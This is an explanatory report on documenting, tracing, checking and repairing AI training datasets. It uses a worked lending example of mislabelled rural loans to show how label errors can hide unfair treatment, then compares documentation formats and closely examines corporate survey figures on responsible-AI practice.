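# Documenting, tracing and repairing AI datasets: how it is done and what organisations report

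## The four practices and what they are meant to achieve

Developers build most AI systems by gathering many examples and running a training program that adjusts a model (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers) until its outputs fit the examples. Faults in the examples tend to reappear in the model, and four practices address these faults. Dataset documentation is a written record of why a dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected and processed it, and what others should and should not use it for. Traceability is the ability to follow data from a source to every model that used it, and from a model back to its sources. A representativeness check compares a dataset with the population the system will be used on. Remediation is the repair of a known flaw under a written plan. Researchers and lawmakers ask for these practices mainly to promote fairness and accountability.

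### Training data and test data

A training dataset holds the examples that the training program fits. A test dataset holds other examples, which developers keep aside until the model is finished and then use to measure how well it works. They keep the two separate because a model can reproduce its training examples and still fail on new ones. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, stress that developers should not use the test data before the final evaluation, or the score will not show how the model handles cases it has not seen. Many developers also set aside validation data to choose between versions of the model during development. The EU's AI Act uses the same three terms and defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation before a system goes on the market (European Commission, *Article 3*).

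A hypothetical lender wants a model to score loan applicants. It has 100,000 past applications on file, all from people who got the loan. Each record holds what the applicant put on the form (income, job, postcode, debts) and a label, the answer the model has to predict, which here is whether the borrower defaulted. The lender uses 80,000 records for training and holds back 20,000, picked at random, for testing. Once in service, the model will estimate each new applicant's chance of default, and the lender will refuse anyone above a certain figure.

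The file leaves out people the lender turned down, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) calls this problem censored feedback. According to its analysis, a lender that never lends to applicants below its old cut-off can end up with a cut-off that is too high and select too few people from minority groups.

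The file has two more faults. About 92,000 of the records come from the lender's own city branches, and the other 8,000 come from a small rural bank that it bought. The first fault is that the two lenders defined default differently and nobody recorded the difference. The lender counts borrowers as defaulters after 90 days without payment, whereas the rural bank counted anyone who was 30 days late. As a result, 1,200 of the rural records are labelled "default", but only 480 of them would be under the lender's rule, so the other 720 labels are wrong. The second fault is that only 8% of the people in the file live in rural districts, compared with about a fifth of future applicants.

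### How a fault in the data becomes a fault in the model

*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) describes this kind of training as using past answers to forecast the future, which goes wrong when those answers are biased. In the lender's file, 15% of rural borrowers carry the default label, against 5% of city borrowers, although by the 90-day rule the two groups default at nearly the same rate (6% and 5%). The training program fits the labels without access to the reason for the gap, and the finished model heavily penalises a rural postcode.

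The test doesn't catch this, because the test records come from the same file. About 1,600 of the 20,000 are rural, and about 144 of those have the wrong label. Suppose the model leads the lender to refuse 200 of the 1,600: 80 real defaulters, 100 people with the wrong label, and 20 whom the file lists as having repaid. Judged by the labels, 20 of these refusals are mistaken, but the true number is 120.

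| Test records | City | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 18,400 | 1,600 |
| Good borrowers, going by the labels | 17,480 | 1,360 |
| Refusals among them | 262 (1.5%) | 20 (1.5%) |
| Good borrowers, going by the 90-day rule | 17,480 | 1,504 |
| Refusals among them | 262 (1.5%) | 120 (8.0%) |

The model turns away reliable rural borrowers more than five times as often as reliable city borrowers, but the lender's own test report would show equal treatment. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar effect in a bank-loan scenario with varying amounts of label error. As the error grew, accuracy kept falling. The model's risk estimates still matched the recorded labels, but for the affected group they moved further from the real outcomes.

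Suresh and Guttag call this measurement bias, in which the label stands in for the thing of interest less accurately for some people than for others. They distinguish it from five other sources of harm. The lender has at least two of those as well, because its training records include too few rural applicants (representation bias) and so do its test records (evaluation bias). It might also have accurate records of an unjust past (historical bias), use a single model for groups whose risks follow different patterns (aggregation bias), or have loan officers who use the score for a purpose its designers didn't intend (deployment bias).

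These problems are worth distinguishing because a fix for one may do nothing for another. Suresh and Guttag give the example of an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague whose model rates women as weaker job candidates also collects more records of women, but his model doesn't improve. His labels were ratings by human assessors, and the new ratings carried the same prejudice. The lender could make the same mistake. Another 12,000 records from the rural bank's archive would raise rural borrowers to about 18% of the file, close to their share of future applicants, but at the same error rate the new records would also add about 1,080 wrong labels.

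*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) compares a biased dataset to a faulty capacitor, a small part whose defect spreads through the whole circuit. One of its examples is a set of three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about darker-skinned women up to 33% of the time. A further problem in lending is that past discrimination may have left some applicants with patchy credit histories, which makes a model's predictions about them less certain even when every entry is correct (*Unequal Uncertainty*, 2025).

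### How each practice depends on the one before

Documentation comes first because the other three practices rely on what it records. One line in the lender's records giving the rural bank's definition of default would have exposed the 720 wrong labels before training began. Gebru and colleagues proposed a record called a datasheet to help both the people who make a dataset and those who might use it. Answering its questions makes the dataset's makers think about their choices, and the answers let potential users judge whether the dataset suits their task. They said they did not intend a datasheet to track provenance or versions, or to prove that a dataset contains what its makers say it contains.

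Tracing therefore takes separate work. It draws on provenance, meaning where data came from, who made it and under what consent or licence, and on lineage, the recorded chain of copies, joins and changes that leads from source data to a trained model. Usage varies, and *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) uses "data provenance" for the whole history, including changes. Tracing cannot start from an undocumented dataset. If nobody recorded that 8,000 of the lender's rows came from the rural bank, there is nothing to search for in the files and models built later. Even a well-described dataset still needs a log of each step. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), which is about following the public's contributions through to changes in an AI system, notes that documentation supports accountability but does not ensure traceability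 by itself.

The link between tracing and representativeness is looser. Representativeness is how closely a dataset matches the population on which the system will be used, in the respects that matter for its task. The lender can count rural postcodes in a file of unknown history, but without tracing it can't explain a shortfall or know whether that file was the one used for training. Processing steps can also change who is in a dataset. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) tested a common automatic cleaning method, which discards records whose labels a model flags as likely mistakes, on a real consumer credit dataset. The method removed default labels at significantly different rates for borrowers in different income brackets. A file that passes a representativeness check could therefore fail it after cleaning. Sometimes the check isn't possible because, as Gebru and colleagues note, makers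 of datasets often lack the demographic details they would need, sometimes for good privacy reasons.

Remediation depends on the practices before it. A remediation plan is a written decision on how a known flaw will be fixed, by whom and by when, and what happens to models already trained on the data. An untraced flaw does its damage through those models. Suppose the lender corrects its 720 labels and retrains the credit model, but a year earlier its collections team had copied the merged file to build another model, which picks the late payers to phone first. Without lineage, nobody thinks of that copy, and it keeps the old labels.

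The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* discusses DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, two public datasets that their makers withdrew after complaints from the research community. Problem datasets like these stayed in circulation, and hundreds of papers kept reporting results from systems trained on them. Users ignored the warnings that came with some datasets, and datasets derived from those left the warnings out.

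The sequence also repeats, since every repair changes the dataset and puts its documentation out of date. Gebru and colleagues ask for an updated datasheet with each new version. In *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020) go further, asking for a maintenance plan from the outset that explains how maintainers will find and fix errors, with a log of every correction. They observe that money is easier to find for creating a dataset than for maintaining it, and they advise against creating one if its creators can neither afford the maintenance nor accept the risk of neglecting it.

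### Fairness and accountability

Fairness here means that a system does not systematically disadvantage some groups, and the usual way to measure it is to compare error rates between groups. The bottom row of the lender's table shows that, of the people who would repay, the model accepts 98.5% in the city and 92% in the country. It therefore fails equality of opportunity, a criterion that requires those two figures to match. Another criterion, demographic parity, requires the model's decisions to be unrelated to group membership, whatever the groups' real rates of default. Suresh and Guttag warn against applying any one criterion everywhere, because decisions that ignore sex or ethnicity may suit hiring, but in medicine those facts can matter to a diagnosis. The Stanford AI Index's *Responsible AI* (2026) illustrates its definition of fairness with an example much like the lender, a bank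 that audits its credit-scoring models for differences in approval and error rates and corrects them before use.

Of the four practices, only representativeness checks and remediation bear directly on fairness, because they can change the data that the model fits. Documentation and tracing leave the model unchanged, but the table suggests that they matter more to fairness than one might expect. With the wrong definition of default in the file, the lender's model would have passed its fairness test.

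An organisation is accountable when it must explain its conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Hutchinson and colleagues, drawing on earlier writers, divide accountability into three phases. The organisation first provides information. A forum, such as a regulator, a court or the public, then discusses the information and asks for more. Finally, the forum imposes consequences. Documentation and traceability belong to the first phase, and Hutchinson and colleagues call such records necessary but not sufficient for accountability. For example, a lender can keep complete files and still not be accountable if no outsider can demand to see them.

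Records do help with what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to a system, no single person answers for the result. Data work is prone to this because the data may come from third parties and the people who labelled it may be unknown. Hutchinson and colleagues propose splitting the making of a dataset into stages and giving each stage a named owner. After a fault is found, a remediation plan similarly names a person responsible for the repair and sets a date for it, so a forum can later ask that person whether the repair took place.

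### From proposals to duties

The modern form of these ideas dates from 2018, when three groups made separate proposals within months of one another. Gebru and colleagues posted the first draft of their datasheets paper on 23 March, borrowing the idea from the sheets that accompany electronic components. In May, Holland and colleagues proposed a label modelled on the nutrition facts on food packets, including a module for a dataset's origin and lineage. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) dealt with language technology, where developers were using text from some populations to build products for others. By January 2020 Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting datasheets inside their product teams. Late in 2020, Hutchinson and colleagues described datasets as infrastructure that everyone relies on and few people want to maintain, and asked for a document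 at every stage of a dataset's life.

The proposals have since turned into questions for organisations. *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2024) reports on a survey in which Stanford researchers and the consultancy Accenture asked large companies about documentation and traceability, representativeness checks and remediation plans. Standards developers have worked on machine-readable formats, though *CroissantMiner* (2026) notes that large-scale analyses still find gaps in the descriptions published with datasets. In the EU, Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data behind high-risk systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). The Act dates from July 2024, but lawmakers amended it in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. These will apply in two steps, in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the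 European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

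## What organisations say they do in surveys

Stanford and Accenture surveyed executives at about 1,000 large companies in February and March 2024. Six of the survey's items concerned data, and three of those cover the four practices. On average, companies reported that they had fully operationalised 2.2 of the six, meaning that they require those measures for all their relevant AI systems. Fewer than 0.6% of companies reported all six and 10% reported none, according to Reuel, who published the results in Stanford's 2024 AI Index.

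These figures rest on organisations' own statements about their practice, which nobody outside has checked. They cover only the companies that named privacy and data governance as a relevant risk, about half of the sample, so "fewer than 0.6%" comes to about three companies.

### Who answered

For *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024), an outside firm recruited respondents through LinkedIn, partnerships and other channels, and rewarded them for taking part. The team kept roughly one in sixteen of about 15,900 responses. It excluded companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and companies that both saw no relevant AI risk and expected no AI regulation. It also excluded respondents who answered unusually fast, gave the same answer throughout, or had no insight into their company's decisions on responsible AI (the usual name for efforts to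 make AI fair, safe and accountable).

These filters favour companies that already pay attention to AI risk. The sample includes no small lenders, clinics or start-ups, and public services make up only 6% of it. The rates across all organisations are probably lower than those in the survey, though nobody can tell by how much.

The respondents were senior. Most of the job titles on the questionnaire's list were board members, chief executives and heads of risk, law, data or technology, and the most junior were vice-presidents and directors of AI engineering. People in these jobs know their company's policy, but they may not know whether a team three levels below them records where its training data came from. Executives could take part even if they only heard about the responsible AI strategy after others had settled it. The data questions had no "don't know" option, so an executive who was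 unsure had to guess or give up.

### What the survey asked

The question on data quality listed these six measures, slightly reworded here:

- assessing, during collection and preparation, whether data are complete, unique, consistent and accurate
- remediation plans for, and documentation of, datasets with shortcomings
- checking that data are representative of the demographic setting in which the finished system will operate
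- regular audits and updates to keep data relevant
- checking that data comply with the relevant laws, and that people have consented to their use where this applies
- a process for dataset documentation and traceability throughout the AI lifecycle

For each measure, the respondent chose one of five answers: "not applied", "assess" (the company is considering the measure but hasn't used it), "ad hoc" (it has used the measure on some occasions), "rolling out" (it has defined requirements and is extending them to all relevant systems) or "fully operationalized" (it requires the measure for all relevant systems). Only the last answer counts towards the 2.2. The 10% of companies with "none" may therefore be using many of the measures without requiring any of them for all relevant systems.

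The top answer describes a rule, so a company can truthfully choose it even if its staff ignore the rule, but not if its engineers document every dataset out of habit without one. The answers also depend heavily on which systems each respondent considered "relevant".

Two of the items also ask about two practices in one question. Suppose the hypothetical lender requires a datasheet for every dataset but keeps no log of copies and joins. No answer to the item on "documentation and traceability" would then be accurate. One executive might choose "fully operationalized" because of the datasheets, and another might choose "not applied". The item on remediation has the same flaw, because a company can write down what is wrong with a dataset and have no plan to fix it. As a result, even a complete set of answers couldn't show how many companies document their datasets, how many can trace them and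 how many have remediation plans.

The representativeness item stands alone, but it mentions only the demographic setting. A hospital whose training scans all came from one make of scanner could pass this check and still have a model that fails on other machines.

Other parts of the questionnaire also covered data. Companies that named transparency as a risk had to say whether they document how they develop a system, including its data sources and limitations. Those that buy AI from others had to say whether they check that the supplier obtained its training data legally. One item under accountability was whether the company publishes documentation that covers its data sources. A company with good records could therefore get credit for them under several headings, or under none if it hadn't named the matching risks.

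### What the companies reported about data

Reuel and colleagues asked companies about measures only for the risks they had called relevant. For privacy and data governance, that was 51%, or roughly 510 companies. "Fewer than 0.6%" therefore means at most three companies, since four would be 0.78%. About 459 companies had fully operationalised at least one of the measures, and about 51 had fully operationalised none.

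Nobody knows what the remaining 490 or so companies do with their data. Some may see little risk because their controls are so good. Others may never have thought about the risk, and leaving them out would make the average look better than it is.

An average of 2.2 out of 6 means that, on average, about 37% of these companies gave the top answer for each measure. If the six measures were equally common and a company's answer on one had nothing to do with its answers on the others, about one of the 510 companies would report all six and about 33 would report none. The survey found about three (0.6%) and 51, which is not far from that. Companies that require one measure therefore seem only slightly more likely than others to require the rest. They may adopt such measures piecemeal. But a company with a serious data programme would probably have most of the six, and busy executives guessing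 at the answers could also produce a weak pattern like this.

The averages by region and industry differ only modestly. The table below sets them beside the results for five fairness measures.

| | Data measures (of 6) | Fairness measures (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| **All companies asked** | 2.2 | 1.97 |
| Asia | 2.31 | 1.80 |
| Europe | 2.26 | 1.94 |
| Latin America | 2.51 | 1.90 |
| North America | 2.16 | 1.98 |
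| Rest of the world | 1.90 | 2.44 |
| Aerospace, automotive and transport | 1.96 | 2.09 |
| Communication, media and technology | 2.52 | 1.96 |
| Financial services | 2.24 | 2.16 |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 2.20 | 1.80 |
| Products | 2.09 | 1.88 |
| Resources | 2.25 | 1.93 |

Reuel warns that not all of the differences are statistically significant, and the results for small groups are especially doubtful. Latin America has the highest average for data, but that average is based on fewer than 50 companies, because the region supplied 9% of the sample and about half of its companies named the risk. With so few, chance alone could shift the average by about 0.3 in either direction. The high average is also surprising because, in the rest of the survey, Latin America had the largest share of companies with no fully operationalised measure of any kind. The industry results leave out public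 services, although governments use AI for decisions in which a flawed dataset can do a lot of harm.

The useful figures for this report's four practices would be the rates for individual measures. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* has an appendix chart captioned "Implemented RAI measures to address data-related concerns", but its text doesn't give a rate for any of the six measures. Reuel's chapter and Accenture's own report on the survey, *From compliance to confidence*, don't give these rates either. Very different patterns could produce the same average of 2.2. For example, if 80% of companies required legal checks and 60% required quality assessments, the other four measures would average only 20%. This pattern is plausible because breaking data protection law can lead to fines and a missing datasheet usually doesn't, but the published averages don't show whether it is correct.

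### What they reported about fairness

Far fewer companies answered the fairness items. Only 29% of the sample called fairness risks relevant, or about 290 companies, and in North America the share was 20%. The survey asked these companies whether they:

- collect representative data, going by the expected users
- open their methods and data sources to auditors or the public
- involve diverse stakeholders in developing or reviewing a model
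- compare a model's performance across demographic groups
- use technical methods to reduce bias during development

The average of 1.97 out of 5 equals 39% per measure, close to the 37% for data. Reuel found no significant variation between regions. The "rest of the world" group has the highest average, 2.44, but this is based on only about 34 companies.

Two of the five fairness measures concern datasets. One, opening data sources to auditors or the public, comes closer than anything else in these questions to accountability as an outsider would understand it. Unfortunately, the paper's appendix charts most other groups of measures but not fairness. The other dataset measure, on representative data, overlaps with the representativeness check in the data question, but the survey put the two questions to different sets of companies. A company that worried about privacy but not fairness would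 have answered only the data question.

This way of selecting respondents matters more for fairness than for data. The hypothetical lender's test report showed equal treatment because the labels were wrong. Its executives would have had no reason to tick fairness as a relevant risk, so they would not have been asked what they do about it. A low level of concern can mean that a company has no problem, or that it can't see the problem because of errors in its data.

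### Why 9% reach the top on organisation and 0.8% on operation

Reuel and colleagues also used the answers to build a maturity model, a scale of how developed a company's practices are. They gave each company two scores from 0 to 100. Organisational maturity covers leadership and process, such as whether the chief executive backs responsible AI, how the company identifies risks and what training it gives staff. Operational maturity covers measures applied to the AI systems themselves, including the data and fairness measures. A score of at least 87.5 puts a company on the top level, "Optimized". On organisational maturity, 9% of companies reached that level, compared with 0.8% on operational maturity, and no company reached it on both.

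The paper presents this as a gap between planning and execution, but some of the gap comes from the scoring. On organisational questions, the five possible answers earn 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points. On operational questions, "fully operationalized" earns 100 and every other answer earns 0, even "rolling out". Suppose a company gives the top answer to six questions out of ten and the second-best answer to the other four. It would score 90 under the organisational rules, which is in the top level, but 60 under the operational rules, which is two levels lower.

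The organisational questions are stricter in one respect. A company with a fully operationalised method of identifying risks gets only 75 points, and needs staff who look out for new risks to get 100. There is good reason to expect a real gap in this direction, because a board can adopt a governance framework once, whereas an operational measure has to be compulsory for every relevant system, and Accenture counts 44 such measures. But the difference between 9% and 0.8% is a poor measure of the gap's size, because the two scores count partial progress differently.

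The average scores also differ widely. The mean for operational maturity was about 35, so a typical company had fully operationalised about a third of the measures that applied to it. The mean for organisational maturity isn't given in the paper's text, but the regression results imply it was about 70. Accenture sorted the same companies into four stages instead of five and left out any that had no responsible AI initiatives. It found 72% in the upper two stages for organisational maturity and about 7% for operational maturity.

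Reuel and colleagues also report that companies with more exposure to AI regulation had lower maturity scores of both kinds, and they suggest that regulation makes the work more complicated. But this finding may be backwards, because the questionnaire numbers the answers about regulation from 1 ("already subject") through 4 ("no") to 5 ("unsure"). If the regression used those numbers unchanged, its negative coefficient means that companies that already face regulation, or expect it soon, reported higher maturity. The paper doesn't mention reversing the numbers, and the averages implied by its results fit the original order better.

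### Later surveys

The Stanford and Accenture team repeated its survey in January and February 2025 with 1,500 companies. Reuel's 2025 AI Index chapter reports that 65% called privacy and data risks relevant, up from 51%, and 35% called fairness risks relevant, up from 29%. The names and examples of some risks changed between the two rounds, which may account for part of the increase. Organisational maturity rose noticeably and operational maturity lagged behind, but the team used the same scoring as before, so the same caution applies. Almost 1,000 companies (65% of 1,500) would have qualified for the data items, but the chapter gives no results for those items, so the 2024 averages remain the team's latest in the AI Index.

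The AI Index has since relied on the consultancy McKinsey for its main survey results. McKinsey's first survey, in 2024, had 759 respondents in more than 30 countries. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, covered about 500 organisations, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). The AI Index labels the two rounds 2024 and 2025, while McKinsey labels them 2025 and 2026.

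McKinsey scores responsible AI maturity from 1 to 4. At level 1 an organisation has developed basic practices, at level 2 it is integrating them, at level 3 it has all the necessary practices in place, and at level 4 it has a comprehensive programme fully running. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3 between the two rounds, so the typical organisation is still integrating these practices. Scores rose from 2.2 to 2.5 in Asia-Pacific (excluding China), from 2.0 to 2.3 in Europe, from 1.8 to 2.2 in Latin America and from 2.1 to 2.2 in North America. The two rounds aren't exactly comparable, because in the second McKinsey added a new part to its model on controlling AI agents (systems that take actions by themselves).

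The 2026 AI Index reports that the share of respondents whose organisation had no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. The drop is too large to be chance, although the two survey rounds may have reached different kinds of organisation. A policy can also leave out datasets. For example, a company whose responsible AI policy tells staff not to paste customer records into a chatbot may still not know what data its own models were trained on.

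Over the same period, action on fairness did not increase. In the first round, 34% of respondents considered equity and fairness a relevant risk and 26% said their organisation was actively mitigating it. In the second round, the figures were 30% and 23%. (Mitigation of damage to the organisation's reputation fell more steeply, from 29% to 22%.) With samples of this size, a change of three or four points could easily be chance. In both rounds, about three people reported mitigation for every four who saw a relevant risk, so any real decline was in concern about fairness at least as much as in the response to it. The Stanford and Accenture surveys, however, showed concern about fairness rising between early 2024 and early 2025. The two series cover different companies and periods, and neither is enough to show which way opinion is moving.

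Only some of these surveys say anything about datasets:

| Survey | Sample | What it asked about datasets | Published result on datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford and Accenture, early 2024 | About 1,000 companies | Six data measures, and items under other headings | Averages, and the shares with all or none |
| Stanford and Accenture, early 2025 | 1,500 companies | Whether data risks are relevant; operational measures scored as in 2024 | No rates for data measures in the AI Index |
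| McKinsey, 2024 | 759 respondents | Data governance as one theme | None on documentation, tracing or repair in the AI Index |
| McKinsey, December 2025 to January 2026 | About 500 organisations | "Data and technology" as one of five themes | Broad maturity scores only |
| Accenture, separate survey, 2024 | 2,000 business leaders | Whether they have enough high-quality data | 48% do not have enough for their generative AI plans |

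In McKinsey's survey, the "data and technology" theme scores higher than governance in every region, but it is too broad to show whether anyone can trace a dataset. Business leaders in Accenture's survey wanted more good data for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). This finding is about the supply of data, and a company can have plenty of data that nobody has documented.

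### How far to trust the answers

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their method is open to social-desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, and self-selection bias, which arises when the people who agree to take part differ from those who don't. They add that surveys tend to draw more positive answers than other ways of collecting data. To limit these effects, they kept responses anonymous, tested the questions beforehand and worded some of them indirectly or in reverse. Anonymity removes some of the reason to exaggerate, but it also prevents anyone from checking a company's answers by asking to see its datasheets.

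Other evidence suggests that executives do overrate their companies. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed senior executives at more than 1,000 large organisations and concluded that many overestimated the progress of their responsible AI programmes. Even so, BCG's *Many Large Organizations Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity* (2021) placed 21% of organisations in its top group, "leading". Three years later, the Stanford and Accenture team placed 0.8% at the top level for operational maturity. Companies are unlikely to have become that much worse. The two teams used different criteria for the top level, and the share of companies that reach it is hard to interpret without knowing those criteria.

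The wording of a question can matter just as much. In both McKinsey rounds, only 8% of organisations reported any AI incident. In the 2025 Stanford and Accenture survey, 47% of respondents reported model bias in the past two years and 55% reported a privacy violation. McKinsey's definition required actual harm, such as injury or a breach of people's rights, while the other survey listed types of incident and covered a longer period, so respondents to both may have answered honestly.

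If most of the error comes from executives flattering their companies, the unflattering results are safer to rely on, because a company has little reason to claim that it requires fewer measures than it does. That makes 2.2 out of 6 a likely upper limit for the companies that answered, and the 10% with no compulsory measure a likely lower limit. An executive might not know about good work further down, but that matters less here than in a survey of practice, because the top answer concerns company-wide rules, which senior people ought to know. Testing these limits requires evidence that doesn't depend on an executive's memory, such as the public disclosures of 2,972 companies that one group of researchers examined, or the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on what they reveal.

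Accenture and McKinsey sell advice on responsible AI, and a survey that finds most companies unprepared helps them sell it. Accenture's report follows its low maturity scores with five priorities drawn partly from its work with clients, and includes executives' estimate that full maturity would raise their AI-related revenue by 18%. McKinsey reports that organisations spending $25 million or more on responsible AI have higher maturity and are more likely to profit from AI, and concludes that such spending creates value. But large, successful companies can afford to spend more on everything, so the link doesn't show that the spending caused the profits. None of this makes the answers to the data items false, but it is a reason to check the questions and denominators before repeating a headline figure.

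Headline figures are also repeated without their sources. The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* reports that under 1% of organisations have fully operationalised responsible AI "in a comprehensive and anticipatory manner". The Forum produced this playbook with Accenture, and the figure is close to the 0.8% for operational maturity. It probably comes from the same series of surveys, in which case it adds no independent support.

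## Writing the documentation of a dataset

An executive can require documentation for every dataset, but someone who works with the data has to write it. The writer needs to find out what happened to the data and explain it in words a stranger can follow.

### Who writes, when and for whom

Gebru and colleagues give this task to the people who create the dataset, but one person seldom knows enough to complete it. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, asked 14 practitioners at a large technology company to fill in a datasheet for a dataset they had used recently. Data scientists who received data ready for modelling often couldn't say how others had collected it, while software engineers closer to the collection struggled with the questions about cleaning and labelling. Only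 one of the 14 asked a colleague to confirm an answer. At the hypothetical lender, the credit team knows how it merged the two files, but perhaps only former staff of the rural bank know when they counted a borrower as a defaulter. It makes sense to make one person responsible for the whole record and for getting each answer from whoever knows it.

Gebru and colleagues advise creators to read every question before collecting any data, then answer each group at the stage it covers. Reading the questions early can change the plan. The lender, for example, could still choose one definition of default before merging the files.

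Gebru and colleagues hope that a dataset's documentation will reach policymakers, consumer advocates and the people whose data the dataset contains, as well as its creators and potential users. Heger and colleagues found that practitioners wrote mostly for themselves, and many left terms and tools unexplained. The lender's credit team would understand the entry "Default: standard definition", but it wouldn't help anyone who doesn't know that the rural bank defined default differently.

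Someone also has to keep the record current. The last part of a datasheet covers who maintains the dataset, how to contact them and how users will hear about changes. A job title is safer than a name because people leave. Whoever holds that job should update the record whenever a new source, cleaning step or label definition changes the data. This is difficult with streaming data, which arrive continuously. Ten of the 14 practitioners chose such a dataset, and one asked how to state the collection period when collection had begun with the company's founding and never stopped. Gebru and colleagues expect creators to adapt the questions in such cases, for example by giving the number of records per second instead of a total.

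### The main formats

A datasheet is the most general format. Its questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (with cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. The version that Heger and colleagues handed out had 51 questions, more than half of them about composition and collection. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage a plain yes or no, and revised them after trials with product teams. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in one section, so the final version spreads them across the others. On the advice of lawyers, Gebru and colleagues also request facts instead of legal judgements. A creator has to describe how people gave consent, for example, but does not have to state whether the dataset complies with the law. The format suits almost any kind of data and makes the people who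 fill it in think, but it is long, and free-text answers are hard to compare across datasets.

Bender and Friedman proposed data statements for documenting language data. A data statement records whose speech or writing a dataset contains and which variety of the language they use, so that readers can judge whether results will carry over to other speakers. It can also describe the people who labelled the text, since their native language may affect how they understand it. A data statement would add little to the documentation of the lender's application forms, but it would be the natural choice if the lender trained a model on recorded phone calls, because a model trained on city callers may misunderstand a rural dialect.

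Holland and colleagues designed the Dataset Nutrition Label for people comparing several datasets. It is quick to read, and its second version puts intended uses first and adds alerts about licence restrictions and possible harms. Although the label is short, somebody has to gather most of the information by hand. Some of the label's questions come directly from datasheets.

Google's Data Cards are also summaries. An early, lightweight version accompanied Open Images, a public image collection. In 2022, Mahima Pushkarna and two colleagues published a full framework, which *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) describes as covering a dataset's whole lifecycle. A Data Card focuses on what readers can't work out from the data alone, such as the reasons behind a choice, and presents it for people with different levels of expertise. It therefore suits a company whose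 lawyers and product managers need to read the same record as its engineers.

Croissant is a machine-readable format for documenting datasets. According to *Croissant* (2024), the format builds on Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that websites use to describe their contents to search engines. Its four layers cover general information such as name and version, the files that hold the data, how records are organised, and what the fields mean for machine learning. Search engines can find a dataset described this way, and common machine-learning tools can load it directly. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) extends Croissant to cover information closer to that in a datasheet, such as how people collected and labelled the data and any known biases. Machine-readable documentation lets a program check thousands of dataset descriptions for missing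 fields, although the program can't tell whether the text in a field is true.

*TEDI* (2025) makes records comparable in another way, by breaking documentation down into 143 narrow questions with verifiable answers. Such questions work well for comparing datasets but leave less room for unexpected information. The yes/no question "Does each record have a label?" would not have captured the rural bank's definition of default.

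An organisation can use more than one of these. The lender could write a datasheet, put a one-page summary in front of it, and store the counts and dates in Croissant so that a program can compare them with the file.

### A datasheet for the lender's file

A shortened datasheet for the lender's 100,000 records might look like this:

| Group of questions | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Motivation | The credit team merged two sets of past loans to train a model that estimates an applicant's chance of default. |
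| Composition | 100,000 applications that led to a loan, 92,000 from our city branches and 8,000 from the rural bank. Each has income, job, postcode, debts and a default label. The file contains nobody whom either lender refused. Rural borrowers make up 8% of it but about a fifth of expected applicants. |
| Collection process | Applicants gave the details on the form. Each lender recorded repayments in its own system. The source record holds the privacy notices. |
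| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Our branches count a borrower as a defaulter after 90 days without payment. The rural bank used 30 days. Of its 1,200 default labels, 720 are wrong under our rule, and nobody has corrected them yet. |
| Uses | Suitable for estimating default among people like our past city borrowers. See the restrictions below. |
| Distribution | Internal only. Ask the credit data manager before copying the file. |
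| Maintenance | The credit data manager answers questions, logs corrections and updates this sheet with every change to the file. |

The restrictions answer one of the hardest questions on the form, "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" Five of the practitioners in the study by Heger and colleagues wrote some version of "no". *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of research on how to word instructions to language models, gives the same answer in its datasheet. But the datasheet's previous answer mentions that all the papers in the dataset are in English, which suggests that the dataset should not be used to draw conclusions about research in other languages.

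The lender could not truthfully answer "no". A useful answer would be: "Do not train or test a model on the rural records until we have corrected the 720 labels. Do not use the file to predict repayment by people we would have refused, because it contains none of them." The reader would then know which records are affected, why, and when the first restriction ends. Anyone who wanted the file for another purpose, as the collections team did, could follow this answer without asking the credit team.

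### Whether documentation changes what people do

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet helps people notice problems. The experiment, also published as a journal article in 2021, involved 23 people who build models, eight of them students. Boyd gave each of them a request from a fictional jewellery chain that wanted to detect faces on camera and later recognise repeat thieves and "suspicious behavior". They also received 171 photographs as a sample of the training data, chosen so that about 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. Eleven participants, selected at random, also got a datasheet with a description of the skewed demographics and a warning that the people pictured might not have agreed to this use. All participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes while planning what to do, and Boyd then interviewed them.

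Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet (64%) raised an ethical issue before the interview, compared with four of the 12 without one (33%). Four of the seven did so while reading the datasheet. One engineer skimmed most of it, joking that the questions didn't matter for the task, but became uneasy about using the photographs after reading that nobody had studied the effects on the people pictured. All four participants who suggested replacing the dataset had a datasheet.

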